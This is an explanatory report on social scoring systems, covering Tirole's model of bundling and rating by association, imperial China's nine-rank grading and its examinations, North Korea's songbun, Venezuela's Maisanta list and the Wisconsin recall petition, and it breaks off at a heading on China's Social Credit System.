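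The threshold for *γ* also depends on the rating being all or nothing. In another version of the model, people choose how much good to do and how far to comply, and the government sets a weight for each, as in a points scheme. Tirole finds that some bundling then always helps a government that wants compliance. His formulas suggest why bundling would tempt even a mildly self-interested government. Suppose people vary as much in their kindness as in their aversion to complying. If compliance gets a tenth of the weight of good deeds, the extra good conduct that comes from reputation falls by only about 1 per cent. A government that cared only about compliance would set the weights equal and lose half of that extra good conduct.

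So the mayor who adds 5 points for "civic gatherings" need not be very autocratic. I think this is more worrying than the extreme case, because residents who look at how much volunteering the score produces would hardly notice the difference.

The harm to good deeds depends partly on the assumption that kindness and dislike of complying are unrelated. If the two are strongly correlated (above about 0.71), giving rallies some weight in the score makes residents do more good deeds than separate ratings would. Welfare can still fall, because residents attend rallies against their will, which counts as a loss.

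### Rating people by their associates

A government can go further and lower people's scores because of whom they associate with. In this version of Tirole's model, citizens first choose whether to comply or dissent, and potential partners see their choice. Two people then pair up if both agree, and each decides whether to treat the other well. The government gives a bad rating to anyone who dissents, treats a partner badly, or associates with a dissenter.

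The citizens divide into three groups. Model citizens comply, treat others well and refuse to associate with dissenters, since they would lose their good rating if they had even one dissenting friend. Dissenters accept that they will get a bad rating and lose contact with model citizens. The third group complies but does no good deeds, so its members get a bad rating anyway. They attend rallies only so that model citizens will keep associating with them.

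The same rule can produce complete obedience or none, depending on what people expect of one another. Suppose that in the same illustrative town, the company of all the residents is worth 0.5 to each of them. If everyone complies, two thirds of the town are model citizens, and all of them would shun a lone dissenter. The dissenter would lose two thirds of 0.5 in company and two thirds of 0.6 in favours, about 0.73 altogether. Residents lose at most 0.5 by complying, so nobody dissents, not even those whom ordinary bundling could not move. If everyone dissents, however, a resident who earned a good rating would lose all company, worth 0.5, and gain at most 0.4 in esteem, so nobody complies.

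Tirole concludes that rating by association, like bundling, works best on people who were not much inclined to dissent and who have mostly weak ties. People whose ties are all strong ignore the rating and keep their friends. People with both kinds of ties can give up even a close friend, because the friend's dissent would ruin their standing with strangers. Other forms of scoring do not cause this loss of friendships. Tirole compares it with East Germany, where the secret police used much cruder technology to make people afraid to trust colleagues and even their own families.

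### Blacklists with economic penalties

So far a bad rating has cost people only esteem, but a low score in Eastmere can also cost a family its market stall. In the online appendix, Tirole adds an economic penalty *P* for everyone on the blacklist, such as higher prices or a ban on buying certain services. The penalty also causes a waste *L*(*P*), because people go without things that were worth more to them than they cost to provide. This waste rises faster as the penalty becomes harsher. The government's objective becomes

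*V* = *W* − E[*L*(*P*)] + *γ*E[*b*]

where E[*L*(*P*)] is the average waste per citizen.

People escape the penalty only if they both do the good deed and comply, so it has the same effect as lowering the cost of the good deed by *P*. In the table, the resident whose compliance cost is 0.5 needed another 0.2 of benefit to do both, so a penalty of 0.3 is enough to change that resident's decision. With the penalty, bundling produces more compliance, at least when penalties are not too large, and becomes more attractive to autocratic governments.

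A government might prefer to penalise only dissent and keep the penalty separate from the rating. Tirole thinks this would be hard to sustain, since people would show others their penalty as an excuse for a bad rating. He does not work out how large a penalty the government would choose, but he expects it to keep using reputation as well because penalties are wasteful. Penalties and reputation also overlap, since a ban from first-class rail travel is embarrassing as well as uncomfortable.

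### Majorities, companies and churches

The model also applies to a democracy. A majority that disapproves of a minority's religion or sexuality takes the government's place, and *b* = 1 means that a member of the minority conforms. Tirole considers a majority that never deals with the minority and cares only whether it conforms. Such a majority always bundles, because it loses nothing when members of the minority stop helping one another. If the majority bears some of that loss, it bundles only when it cares enough about conformity. This is Madison's fear about a town where most voters share a church, and it shows that having citizens choose the criteria together, as van 't Klooster relies on them to do, does not protect a minority.

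Private bodies can do the same without any power to fine or imprison. The travel site Booking.com ranks hotels by what guests think of them, but also by whether they pay its commission on time, which matters more to Booking.com than to guests. Churches have expelled members for drunkenness and for criticising the leadership, and outsiders often could not tell which was the reason. An online platform could even report a politician's good work to voters only if the politician is also lenient with the platform over taxes or competition law.

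The same equations can describe a government that means well. Suppose people want to look loyal to their own circle but do not care whether they look like good citizens, and *b* = 1 means contributing to something everyone needs, such as cutting pollution. Bundling the two then produces contributions that nobody would otherwise make. Tirole finds that a benevolent government bundles exactly when this raises citizens' welfare, even though people become less helpful within their own circles. Bundling can therefore help or harm citizens, depending on whom the second act serves, and a government that wants people to attend its rallies will claim that the rallies serve everyone.

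### Assumptions and the safeguard

The political result depends most on the assumption that people care about one another's kindness but not one another's politics. In a bitterly divided town, being on the blacklist might earn a resident admiration. Tirole extends the points version to allow for this and finds that compliance generally falls when people gain esteem by seeming to dislike the government's line. He also assumes that everyone understands what a rating means, but accepts that people may at first mistake a bundled rating for a pure measure of good character, which would make it more powerful than the model predicts.

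The model also assumes that dissenters cannot hide from the government. *Safe Spaces* (Tirole, 2026) does not deal with scores, but its model lets people conceal contested views, with some difficulty, from those who disagree. When hiding is easy, they retreat among like-minded people, and both sides suspect moderates because nobody can tell them from secret activists. Some moderates then take a side they would rather not take. A bundled score might similarly fill the rallies while leading opponents to hide their views, so a council could easily overestimate what it had achieved.

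Tirole treats the government as a single actor with accurate data, which leaves out officials who falsify records, such as a clerk who deletes a cousin's fine. Kessinger and Plotkin fill part of this gap with a model in which members of the judging institution can sell good reputations. They find that sufficiently frequent audits can stop bribery from spreading.

A government might also use force instead of scores. Tirole argues that repression becomes expensive once it extends beyond a small minority and that it attracts condemnation abroad. Still, he does not expect scores to replace repression everywhere, and he thinks this is least likely where social ties are strong and many people object. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models how people decide how much dissent to express to an authority under different systems of punishment.

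Tirole's paper offers examples but no statistical test. The closest real-world counterpart to bundling may be the "social responsibility" category in company scores in Zhejiang, China. *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) identifies this category as the reason politically connected firms score higher.

Tirole concludes from the model that the score should exclude contested conduct, especially conduct from which the government, a majority or a platform could gain, and should also exclude people's associates. Publishing good deeds and rally attendance separately would be a weaker protection. That would remove the reputational pressure to attend rallies, but if the council can also penalise people for missing them, anyone who minds the penalty more than attending will still go. Keeping rallies out of the records would remove both pressures.

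It is hard to decide what counts as contested. In *Privacy and the Control of Citizens*, a lecture for the Kyiv School of Economics, Tirole (2022) treats pollution and crime as uncontested, and politics, religion and sexual orientation as contested. But he also lists the spreading of fake news as a criterion that governments can manipulate, since nearly everyone disapproves of lies and a government can call its critics liars. A council that wants to score attendance at rallies will likewise call them community events. Someone other than the council therefore has to decide what is contested. Tirole names an independent supreme court as the first defence, but warns that such courts have proved fragile. He also advises democracies not to leave behind data that an autocratic successor could use. Eastmere's rule of deleting entries after twelve months would partly achieve this, but never recording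 who attended rallies would leave no attendance data for a successor to use.

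## Imperial China's nine-rank grading and the examinations that replaced it

Tirole's model assumes that the government has accurate data on everyone it rates. Imperial China had to get its data from officials with families and friends they might favor. From 220 until the 580s, assessors called *zhongzheng* ("impartial and just") graded educated men from one to nine, and the grade helped determine which government posts a man could hold. Leading families soon gained great influence over the grades. Written examinations later removed much of the officials' discretion, although they never gave the poor an equal chance.

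### Why Chen Qun introduced the grades

Under the Han dynasty, local officials nominated men of good character or talent for government posts, and the nominees took an examination in the capital. By the second century, these officials relied heavily on local notables, who met to discuss the district's young men and rated them informally.

Civil war then broke up the empire and drove many of these families from their homes. Du You writes in the *Tongdian*, a history of Chinese institutions he completed in 801, that with so many people displaced, the state had nowhere to check a candidate's record (Chinese Text Project, *Imperial Examinations 2*). The rulers of Wei, the northernmost of the three states that emerged from the war, also distrusted the notables, whose opinions had influenced who governed.

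In 220, Chen Qun, the minister of personnel in Wei, tried to solve both problems by appointing an assessor for each province and each commandery, a district within a province. The assessor came from the area, so he was expected to know its people, but he also held a post in the central government, so he answered to the ruler. Every three years he gave each educated man a grade from one, the highest, to nine, and wrote a short description of him. The ministry used the grade to choose the man's first post. Men with high grades got prestigious posts and often rose to the top of the government, while men with low grades usually stayed in minor posts for life.

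Government offices also had nine ranks, which some summaries confuse with the grades given to people. A man with a high grade could still start in a low-ranking office. Watanabe's (渡邉) article *九品中正制度と性三品説* quotes a contemporary joke about the grades. An earlier historian had sorted famous people of the past into nine classes, and the official Sun Chu remarked that Chen Qun had taken this register of ghosts and used it to grade the living. One modern historian inferred that people were graded before offices were ranked, but Miyazaki Ichisada, whose account of the system became standard in Japan, thought that the two practices began together.

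Conduct affected the grades. A man known for good behaviour might move up from grade five to four, and one who behaved badly might drop from five to six. Xi Shen, a devoted son, lost a grade because he arranged an irregular burial. The historian Chen Shou's career stalled for years because he had let a maid prepare his pills while he was in mourning.

Officials in Wei had already shown how easily people can fake good conduct. Shortly before 220, two of its personnel officers favoured frugal men, so officials dirtied their clothes, hid their carriages and carried their own food to the office. The adviser He Qia warned that such an extreme standard would encourage pretence.

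### How leading families gained control

Prominent families' control of the grading began with the choice of assessors. After the wars, most people with enough local standing and knowledge to judge a whole district came from these families. An assessor knew his own relatives and their friends best, and often gave them high grades.

The assessor could not know every man he graded. According to Liu Yi, a minister who later attacked the system, one territory might have as many as a thousand men to grade. Some had moved away or worked elsewhere, and the assessor would not even recognise their faces. For the men he did not know, he would have needed information he could look up, and a father's career was much easier to establish than a son's honesty. Even an assessor with no favourites might therefore have given officials' sons higher grades.

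The appointment procedure encouraged this. Under the Jin dynasty, which replaced Wei in the mid-260s, the ministry had to ask the assessor where a candidate lived and which offices his father and grandfather had held. Du You concludes that the assessors could tell a man's pedigree but no longer whether he was wise or foolish.

High grades then got the sons of leading families into influential posts, where some of them helped choose the next assessors and preferred men from families like their own. The assessors rewarded birth in practice while still claiming to measure virtue and talent, so nobody had to rewrite the criteria.

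By the time of the Qi dynasty, which ruled southern China from 479 to 502, men from the top families entered office at twenty and men from lesser families at thirty. Some applicants added years to their age and altered their appearance to enter sooner. Families also worked hard at arranging useful marriages and calling on influential people. This was rent-seeking, since it helped them get posts without making anyone better at governing.

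As early as about 249, the Wei commander Xiahou Xuan proposed a remedy in which assessors would report only on conduct, the heads of government offices would report on their subordinates' ability, and the ministry would compare the two reports before appointing anyone. If an appointee proved unfit, the ministry would know whose report to blame. Like Madison, Xiahou Xuan wanted to divide the work between offices, but his offices all answered to the same ruler. Sima Yi, who had just seized control of the government, replied that he could not make such a change and would leave it to someone more capable.

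### Liu Yi's memorial

Liu Yi sent the first Jin emperor a memorial, a formal letter of advice, that listed eight harms of the grades and asked him to abolish them. In its best-known line, he wrote that the upper grades contained no humble families and the lower grades no powerful ones. The Chinese Text Project reproduces Du You's version of the text.

Several of the harms came from unchecked power. Assessors raised and lowered people as they liked, ranking outstanding men below ordinary ones. Nobody reviewed their decisions or punished them for bad ones, and the people they wronged had no redress. They judged men they knew by personal likes and dislikes, and relied on reputation in government offices, rumour and connections for the rest. The court had created the post of provincial assessor to settle local disagreements about people's merits, but Liu Yi thought it spread those disagreements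 and turned senior ministers into enemies.

The system would have had other faults even if every assessor had been honest. Offices require different abilities, and a single grade could not show what a man was good at. The written description might show it, but a low grade could still keep him out of a post that suited him. The grade could also count for more than his work, so a low one might hold back an official who had served well in a senior post while a man who had achieved nothing moved up.

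The last harm was that, by Liu Yi's time, assessors no longer stated a demoted man's faults or a promoted man's merits, although earlier edicts had required them to record both good and bad conduct. He argued that people would therefore neglect their conduct and cultivate contacts instead. If he was right, the grades discouraged the behaviour they were supposed to reward.

Another minister, Wei Guan, called for the system to be abolished, but it survived for almost three more centuries. One likely reason is that the emperor depended on the families who benefited. De Crespigny (1991), in *The Three Kingdoms and Western Jin*, describes how the great families had helped the Sima family take the throne, though he does not discuss the grading of candidates. When the court tried to limit these families' land and dependants, the officials in charge either belonged to such families or were easily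 intimidated by them.

Ji Yan, a minister and determined reformer in the rival southern state of Wu, reviewed the officials of three departments, demoted most of them by several steps and sent the corrupt ones to army posts. The officials protested loudly and accused him of personal bias, and he killed himself. Du You portrays him as harsh but sincere. An impartial scorer who rates powerful people needs protection from them, and Ji Yan had too little.

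### How complete the capture was

Liu Yi was arguing for abolition, and he probably exaggerated in his line about humble families. Yang (2021), in *Dispelling the Myth of the "Tang-Song Transition Theory"*, cites the historian Wang Zhenglu's count of 234 officials who served before 317 and have biographies in the official history of the Jin. Of these, 59 (25 per cent) came from the lower classes, and 13 of the 59 reached one of the top three ranks of office.

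This shows that some outsiders succeeded, but not what grades they received. Several of the thirteen, such as Tao Kan, were generals who made their names in the wars around the dynasty's collapse, when military skill could matter more than a grade. The lower classes also made up most of the population, so they were badly underrepresented even with a quarter of the biographies.

Yang also points out that the leading families were not a legal nobility. Their members could not inherit posts, and families rose and fell. A strong emperor could also capture a ranking himself. In the seventh century, a Tang emperor rearranged the official ranking of families, putting his own in the first class and moving the eminent Cui family down to the third.

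Historians have long disagreed about the balance of power between the throne and the families. Satō's (佐藤) *曹魏文・明帝期の政界と名族層の動向* describes a Japanese dispute of the 1950s and 1960s over whether to stress the families' independence from the emperor or his power over them. Tanaka's (田中) *魏晋南朝貴族制研究史（上）* reports that the debate faded without a consensus.

In Miyazaki's standard account, a system meant to judge talent and virtue gradually came to favour birth, until an aristocracy held what a later history calls "second grade by family standing". The article *門地二品について* notes that Chinese scholars interpret this phrase differently. The sources may also exaggerate the importance of a few great names, because official histories mostly record people who held high office. De Crespigny thinks this has distracted scholars from the much larger group of local gentry. Capture seems to have been strong but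 incomplete, though no surviving count of the grades shows exactly how strong it was.

The comparison with social scoring has limits too. The assessors graded educated men who might hold office, not farmers. They could consider many kinds of conduct, even a burial, but a bad grade mainly affected a man's career, while a social score can also affect housing or travel. Still, any government that rates character faces the assessors' difficulty of judging large numbers of people whom its officials do not know.

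### Examinations and covered names

Examinations were older than the grades and continued alongside them, though they usually led to lesser posts. From the late fifth century, governments in the north relied more on examinations, and the Sui dynasty abolished the grades in the 580s or 590s. Only nominees could take the examinations until 622, when the first Tang emperor let men put themselves forward. He was so short of officials that he brought the assessors back two years later, but the leading families had moved away from their home districts and no longer knew the people there, and the revival soon failed.

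Connections still helped in the Tang examinations. Candidates sent examiners samples of their writing beforehand, and the examiners took reputation into account. In 789 the emperor demoted an examiner who had passed many sons of powerful officials, and in the next century emperors repeatedly struck such candidates off the pass list or ordered a new test.

These corrections could also be unfair. In 846 the poet Du Mu, a grandson of Du You, protested that officials' sons now had to hide like mice in their burrows. In 985 a Song emperor cancelled the degrees of several relatives of senior officials because people would suspect favouritism even if the relatives had earned them.

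The Song dynasty (960–1279) developed a better safeguard against favouritism. It banned candidates from circulating their work before the examination. Clerks covered the name on each script and copied out the answers so that the examiner could not identify a candidate by his name or handwriting. Later dynasties kept these rules and punished cheating and bribery with demotion, flogging, exile or death.

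### Who benefited

Examinations seem to have weakened inherited advantage even before the Song. Among Tang men whose epitaphs record their careers, sons of high-ranking fathers tended to hold higher ranks themselves if they had not passed an examination, but the father's rank made no detectable difference for those who had. Only families of some standing could afford an epitaph, so this shows greater equality within the elite but provides little evidence about farmers.

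Over the following centuries, the office of chief minister became more open to men from outside official families. In the seventh century, between 60 and 80 per cent of chief ministers had fathers who had held office, compared with below 20 per cent under the Qing (1644–1911). Ministers also found it harder to pass on their position. Before 1200, about half of them had at least one son in office, compared with about 6 per cent after the sixteenth century. The records are uneven, but the more complete lists of sons who also became ministers show a similar decline.

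Covering candidates' names was not the only change that opened office to more families. Rebellions and wars had destroyed many of the old families in the Tang capitals, printing made books cheaper, and the state opened more schools. Governments also slowly restricted the hereditary right of officials' sons to enter office without the main examination. Anonymous marking did not affect those who used that right. In 1213, according to the historian John Chaffee, 52.5 per cent of administrators in the sixth to ninth ranks had entered through family privilege, and only 40.8 per cent held the highest examination degree.

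Women could not sit the examinations, and many men could not pay for books or leave farm work for years to study. Chaffee estimates that about one candidate in two passed the prefectural examination in 1009, but only one in 200 in 1275. Families that could pay for many years of study therefore had a great advantage, which covering candidates' names did not remove.

Sons of officials kept some advantage even among men who passed. Records of about 74,000 holders of the highest degree, from the tenth century to 1903, show that 2.14 per cent of those whose fathers had held office finished in the top group, compared with 1.38 per cent of the others. This advantage generally shrank over time, while that of candidates from densely populated, more developed regions grew. Men could also bypass the examination by buying their way into government service. The historian Ping-ti Ho estimates that in 1764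 about 22 per cent of local officials in the fourth to seventh ranks had done so.

### What anonymous marking could not prevent

Anonymous marking limited the examiners' power but not the emperor's. In 1397 all 51 men who passed the palace examination came from China's richer south. The first Ming emperor executed several senior officials, read the scripts himself and passed another 61 men, all from the north. His choice may have made the government more representative, but nobody could have stopped him from choosing his friends instead.

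The emperor also controlled what candidates had to study. From the fourteenth century, the government recognised only one school of Confucian thought in the examinations, and the tests increasingly emphasised memorisation and loyalty to the emperor. This resembles Tirole's bundling, because a man who wanted a post had to show ability and mastery of the government's doctrine in the same essay, and he could not disagree with the doctrine even though his name was covered.

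Rulers may have gained from this. Across 112 historical states in Europe and Asia, rulers who held at least one such examination stayed in power about 4.8 years longer than those who held none. But a ruler who survives longer has more chances to hold one, so the figure is weak evidence that examinations kept rulers in power.

A government that scores conduct would find it difficult to copy the Song safeguard of covering candidates' names. An examiner can judge an essay without knowing who wrote it, because he needs only what is on the page, but someone who reports whether a man treated his parents well has to know who the man is. In Eastmere, the clerk could decide doubtful cases with the names covered, but the charity coordinator who signs the attendance sheets would still know every volunteer.

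## Records of political loyalty in North Korea, Venezuela and the United States

A government that wants to reward its supporters and punish its opponents needs to know who they are, and it can often find out from records that people supplied for another reason. North Korea's police hold a file on the political background of everyone aged 17 or over. In Venezuela, the signatures on a petition against the president became a searchable list of opponents. In the United States, Wisconsin published a similar petition in 2012, which made it possible to check whether the public employees who had signed it lost pay.

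### How North Korea classifies families

The North Korean state gives each citizen a label, called *songbun* ("ingredients"), according to how loyal it expects that person to be. Collins (2012), in *Marked for Life*, divides songbun into two parts. One is family origin, which covers what parents, grandparents, uncles, aunts and cousins did, especially before Korea's liberation from Japanese rule in 1945. The other is the person's own work and behaviour. Together they put the person in the core, wavering or hostile class. North Koreans call the core class tomatoes, because they are red all the way through, the wavering class apples, because they are red only on the outside, and the hostile class grapes.

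The classes began as an attempt to overturn the old social order. After 1945 the new communist authorities took land from landlords, removed people who had worked for the Japanese administration, and checked the backgrounds of their replacements. Four in five people were peasants, so the policy was probably popular. The ruling party then extended the checks to everyone. It moved "impure elements" to isolated areas between 1958 and 1960, and by 1970 it had sorted the population into three classes and 51 categories. Investigators checked relatives as distant as second cousins, and at one stage they produced five tonnes of paperwork a day.

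A policy meant to raise the poor thus created a new hereditary order, in which a landlord's grandchildren still inherit his classification. North Korea used family origin as a criterion from the start, whereas China's nine grades came to favour pedigree only gradually.

Nobody outside the government knows how many people each class contains. One count from the early 1970s put 7.9 million people out of 15 million in the hostile class, while writers today often quote a figure of 27 per cent. Collins cites one leading expert who considers any exact count useless.

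North Korea's national police, the Ministry of Public Security, open a file on each person at 17, when school leavers hand in a form about their family and give their finger and palm prints. Officers update the file every two years. People have 15 days to report a change such as a new address. The supervisor of each housing unit, a group of 15 to 40 households, helps the police record births, deaths and new arrivals. To classify someone, the local police chief and the registration officers agree on a recommendation and pass it to the local party secretary. The secret police and the armed forces register their own staff.

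Collins bases much of this on a 1993 police manual obtained by the Committee for Human Rights in North Korea, which published his book. According to the manual, the investigations were meant to protect Kim Jong-il, who was in line to lead the country, and investigators had to "sort out the hostile class without exception". In December 2003 the police began to computerise the files with a program whose name Collins translates as "Faithful Servant". An officer at any provincial, city or county terminal can now open any citizen's file.

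### What songbun decides

Songbun affects access to higher education, housing, food, employment and public office, according to the UN Secretary-General's report *Situation of Human Rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022). Refugees told UN staff that only the core class may live in Pyongyang, where public services are better. The state assigns people of low songbun to remote regions, where many do heavy work in mines and on farms. Songbun can also influence the length of a prison sentence and whether a convict goes to a political prison camp.

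North Koreans can lose a good classification more easily than they can improve a bad one. Collins writes that moving up takes a lifetime of devotion to the party and the Kim family, and is rare even then. A political crime moves the offender to the bottom, along with relatives up to the third degree. In Tirole's model of rating by association, citizens could protect themselves by dropping a dissenting friend. North Koreans cannot choose different relatives, so the rule mainly deters would-be dissenters, who know that their parents and children would suffer too.

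The state's hold on daily life weakened in the 1990s, when the system that distributed food through workplaces collapsed during a famine. People began to trade in informal markets, and those who made money could buy some of what their songbun denied them, such as a college place, a better home or a way out of trouble with the police. Some analysts concluded that money had replaced songbun. Collins disagrees, because the markets did not change who got heavy jobs or who made policy, and the officials who collected bribes had high songbun themselves.

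Refugees who left North Korea young tend to think that songbun matters less than it did, while those in their late thirties or older insist that it still matters. Collins suggests that the younger refugees had less time to experience its effects. But they also grew up after the markets had spread, so both groups may be describing their own lives accurately.

Bribery has since become a necessity, according to *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), a report by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR). Almost all the former senior officials OHCHR interviewed admitted that they could not avoid taking bribes, because their salaries were low and they had to raise money for their organisations. In Eastmere, a bribe would spoil a measure that might otherwise be useful. In North Korea, it often buys something the state had no good reason to forbid, such as travel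 or trade, and OHCHR warns that less corruption would leave people with even fewer choices. But bribes help only those who can pay, and people whom songbun has kept in mines and on farms probably have the least money.

The markets that supplied this money have also shrunk. The government tolerated them until 2020, when it began to treat private trade as "anti-socialist behaviour". It has reportedly cut their opening hours and made permission to trade harder to get. Songbun may therefore have regained some of its influence, though this is an inference from the rules on trade. OHCHR describes discrimination by songbun as pervasive throughout the decade to 2025 but does not compare individual years.

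### How far the evidence rests on refugees

The North Korean government denies that songbun exists, but the manual is strong evidence that it does, because it came from the police. The state also made a film in 1987 about a worker who suffers for having relatives in South Korea.

Evidence about how songbun affects people's lives comes almost entirely from people who have left North Korea. Collins interviewed more than 75 refugees, and OHCHR spoke to 314 people for its 2025 report. These people are not a random sample of North Koreans, and many had good reason to dislike the government. New witnesses have also become scarce. The United Nations counted 1,047 escapees reaching South Korea in 2019 but only 63 in 2021, most of whom had left North Korea before the pandemic. The broad picture is credible because so many separate accounts agree, but these accounts cannot show how much difference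 songbun makes on average, or how often people overcome it with money.

The foreword to *Marked for Life* suggests that songbun may have decided who starved in the 1990s, but the statistics it cites don't show this. Its evidence is that the proportions of children with no, moderate and severe malnutrition in a 1998 survey resembled the sizes of the three songbun classes. The proportions it quotes add up to 110 per cent, and even a perfect match would not show that the starving children came from the hostile class.

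### From a petition to a blacklist in Venezuela

The data from Venezuela are much better because economists obtained the list itself. Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, and the constitution adopted that year allowed a vote to remove an elected official if a fifth of the electorate signed a petition. The Supreme Court blocked his opponents' first petition, from November 2002, and the Electoral Council rejected their second because people had signed it before the midpoint of Chávez's term. Nearly 3.5 million people signed the third at official stations over four days in late 2003. After a long dispute about which signatures were valid, the vote took place in August 2004, and Chávez won with 59 per cent.

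Luis Tascón, a legislator who supported Chávez, posted the signers' names from the first petition on his website and later added those from the other two. He said this would let people check whether the opposition had forged their signatures. Other messages were more threatening. A billboard in Caracas read "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not", and Chávez said on television that the names of those who signed against him would go down in history.

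In the spring of 2004, the names from the third petition went into a simple computer program known as Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. A user entered an identity card number and saw the person's name, birth date and address, and whether they had signed. The screen also showed whether the person took part in several government social programmes, so whoever made it had combined electoral and welfare records. It did not show officials whether the Electoral Council had questioned a signature.

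The lists disappeared from the websites after the recall vote, but by then Maisanta was spreading through government offices. People soon began to report losing their jobs because of it.

### What signing cost

Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues tested these reports in *The Price of Political Opposition* (2009) by matching Maisanta to Venezuela's national household survey. They matched people by date of birth, sex and parish (about 25,000 inhabitants on average), because few people share all three. When several voters shared all three, the researchers kept them only if all had made the same choice about signing. The final sample was 145,937 people from surveys between 1997 and 2006, about a third of whom had signed at least one petition.

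A direct comparison of earnings after 2004 would have been misleading, because signers had more schooling and already earned about 9.5 per cent more than other people. The economists therefore measured how the gap changed. Leaving out some control variables and a separate term for 2003 and 2004, their equation is

ln(earnings) = *α*(year) + *γ* × Signed + *β* × Signed × After

where *α* (alpha) is the level for people who did not sign in a given year, Signed is 1 for signers and 0 for others, and After is 1 in 2005 and 2006. The usual gap between the two groups is *γ* (gamma, which has nothing to do with Tirole's *γ*), and *β* (beta) is the change in that gap once officials had the program. If signers' pay rose by 10 per cent while everyone else's rose by 15, *β* would show a loss of roughly 5 per cent.

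The gap was stable until 2004. Signers' earnings then fell by about 5 per cent relative to those of non-signers, and the share with a job fell by 1.5 percentage points. In the version that Hsieh and colleagues published in 2011, employment falls by 1.3 points and earnings still fall by 5 per cent.

The most convincing result comes from comparing the petitions. Only the third was in Maisanta, and its signers lost 8 or 9 per cent of their earnings, while people who had signed only the earlier ones had no loss that the economists could detect. If signers had lost earnings just because they were the kind of people who opposed Chávez, both groups should have lost. But the earnings of the third petition's signers had already fallen by about 3 per cent in 2003 and 2004. Perhaps some employers had used the lists on the web, or perhaps the two groups' earnings were starting to diverge for another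 reason.

The share of signers in public employment also fell by 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the usual level, and more of them worked in the informal sector, where pay and security are poor. Some of the shift into informal work came before 2005, so the program cannot have caused all of it.

Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether signers' earnings fell because conditions had worsened for educated workers, or in the industries where many signers worked. They found no such fall among people who had signed nothing but had similar schooling, occupations or employers' industries. They also surveyed 1,248 people in 2008, and about a tenth of those who had changed jobs between 2002 and 2007 said that politics had played a part. That was fewer than twenty people, so the survey illustrates the main result more than it confirms it.

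The study cannot show that any particular manager looked up any particular worker. Most families dropped out of the household survey within three years, so the economists compared groups in different years instead of following the same people. Their figure also includes losses other than dismissals, such as those of signers who resigned before they could be dismissed. Even so, the timing and the difference between the petitions make the results hard to explain without the list.

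Punishing signers may also have made the whole country poorer, since people moved out of jobs that suited them. The economists assumed that workers and employers share equally in the value of a good match, so employers lost as much as workers did. They therefore doubled the 5 per cent fall in earnings and multiplied it by the 33.7 per cent of people who had signed, which gives a loss of about 3.4 per cent of national output. They call this a rough calculation, and it may well be too high, because a signer who did the same work for less pay lost money without reducing the country's output.

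The government of Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, revived Maisanta's link between political and welfare records in another form. In 2017 it introduced the *carnet de la patria* ("homeland card"), an identity card with a scannable code that it uses to distribute food and cash payments. During the 2018 presidential election, governing-party stalls near polling stations invited voters to have their cards scanned. The scan could not show how someone had voted, but people who depended on the payments might reasonably have feared losing them if they stayed away.

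### A published petition in Wisconsin

In January 2012, opponents of Scott Walker, Wisconsin's Republican governor, submitted petitions for a vote to remove him. According to Marquette Law School, election staff scanned some 450,000 sheets so that anyone could inspect them. Scans are hard to search, and the ACLU of Wisconsin, a civil liberties group, warned the state that a database would make it much easier to find individuals. A website called Verify the Recall soon offered the signers' names in searchable form. Walker won the vote that June, according to Ballotpedia's *Scott Walker recall, Wisconsin (2012)*, and his administration continued to employ thousands of people who had signed the petitions.

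Wisconsin's civil service laws protect most state employees, who are called "classified", but not a much smaller "unclassified" group that includes senior officials and some lawyers. Foy (2024), in *When Individual Politics Become Public*, used this difference to test whether the laws prevent political punishment. He matched names on the petition to the state's payroll from 2006 to 2017, using counties to separate people who shared a name and dropping the most ambiguous cases. In 2011 the sample contained 23,648 classified employees, of whom 54 per cent signed, and 913 unclassified employees, of whom 38 per cent signed.

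Foy compared each signer's pay before and after the disclosure with that of non-signers who had held the same job title and had similar experience. Unclassified signers earned about 3 per cent less a year than they otherwise would have, or roughly $2,500 on the group's average salary. Most classified signers lost nothing. They were also no more likely than their colleagues to leave state employment.

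The two groups differ in pay and seniority as well as legal protection. Unclassified staff earned $84,000 on average in 2011, compared with $52,000 for classified staff, and a governor has more reason to care about the politics of senior people. Foy's online appendix partly addresses this by including only non-administrators who earned more than the median. The loss was still about 3 per cent for unclassified signers and close to zero for classified ones. Among the state's lawyers, there is no sign that signers were worse at their jobs. They had attended similarly ranked law schools and had no more disciplinary cases than non-signers.

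The results are less reassuring for classified administrators, who were managers with civil service protection. The estimated losses for those who signed range from 1.8 to 3.3 per cent, though most of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no loss. Civil service protection may work less well for people close to political appointees, or much of an ordinary clerk's protection may come from politicians' lack of interest in a clerk's opinions.

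Evidence from the federal government fits the main result. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registration. Political appointees came and went with the party in power, but civil servants did not, even though many of them disagreed with their political leaders. The studies reviewed in *The Economics of Civil Service Protections* suggest that, overall, protecting civil servants' jobs improves public services, even though it could also keep bad employees in their jobs.

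The Wisconsin case partly supports both sides of the dispute about whether scoring is dangerous in itself. As Reijers would expect, a list of political opponents did harm in a democracy with independent courts. But the clear losses were among a few hundred people whom the civil service laws did not cover, whereas in Venezuela they affected a large part of the electorate. That favours Van 't Klooster's view that the institutions around a rating mostly determine how much harm it does.

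### Records without a public benefit

No impartial scorer would use any of these records to measure good conduct. Whether someone's grandfather owned land does not show whether they help their neighbours, and signing a petition is a lawful part of politics. The governments also did not need to hide the political test by bundling it with good deeds, as the government in Tirole's model does, because they could influence people through jobs and housing instead of esteem. Defenders of scoring can therefore argue, with some justification, that these cases do not count against awarding points for volunteering.

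The petitions are more relevant to what happens to data after a government has collected it. Names must be kept so that someone can verify the signatures, and publishing them lets people detect forgeries. In Venezuela, a list with this purpose became a list of enemies within a few months. Eastmere's rule of deleting entries after twelve months would have been too slow, and deleting the original would not have removed the copies in government offices.

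An electoral authority could publish the totals and let each voter look up only their own entry. That would have met Tascón's stated concern about forgery without revealing to others who had signed. But it would also make the count harder for outsiders to check. This matters when they distrust the authority, and Venezuela's Electoral Council had a pro-government majority. The main weakness is that the authority would still hold the names, and a government that controlled it could pass them on in private.

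Wisconsin's civil service laws instead limited what a manager could do to a person whose name anyone could look up. Such protection still works if the names leak, but it covers only the decisions the law mentions. A rule about public employees' pay would not help a signer who needed a flat or a market stall from the same government.

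## China's Social Credit System for individuals

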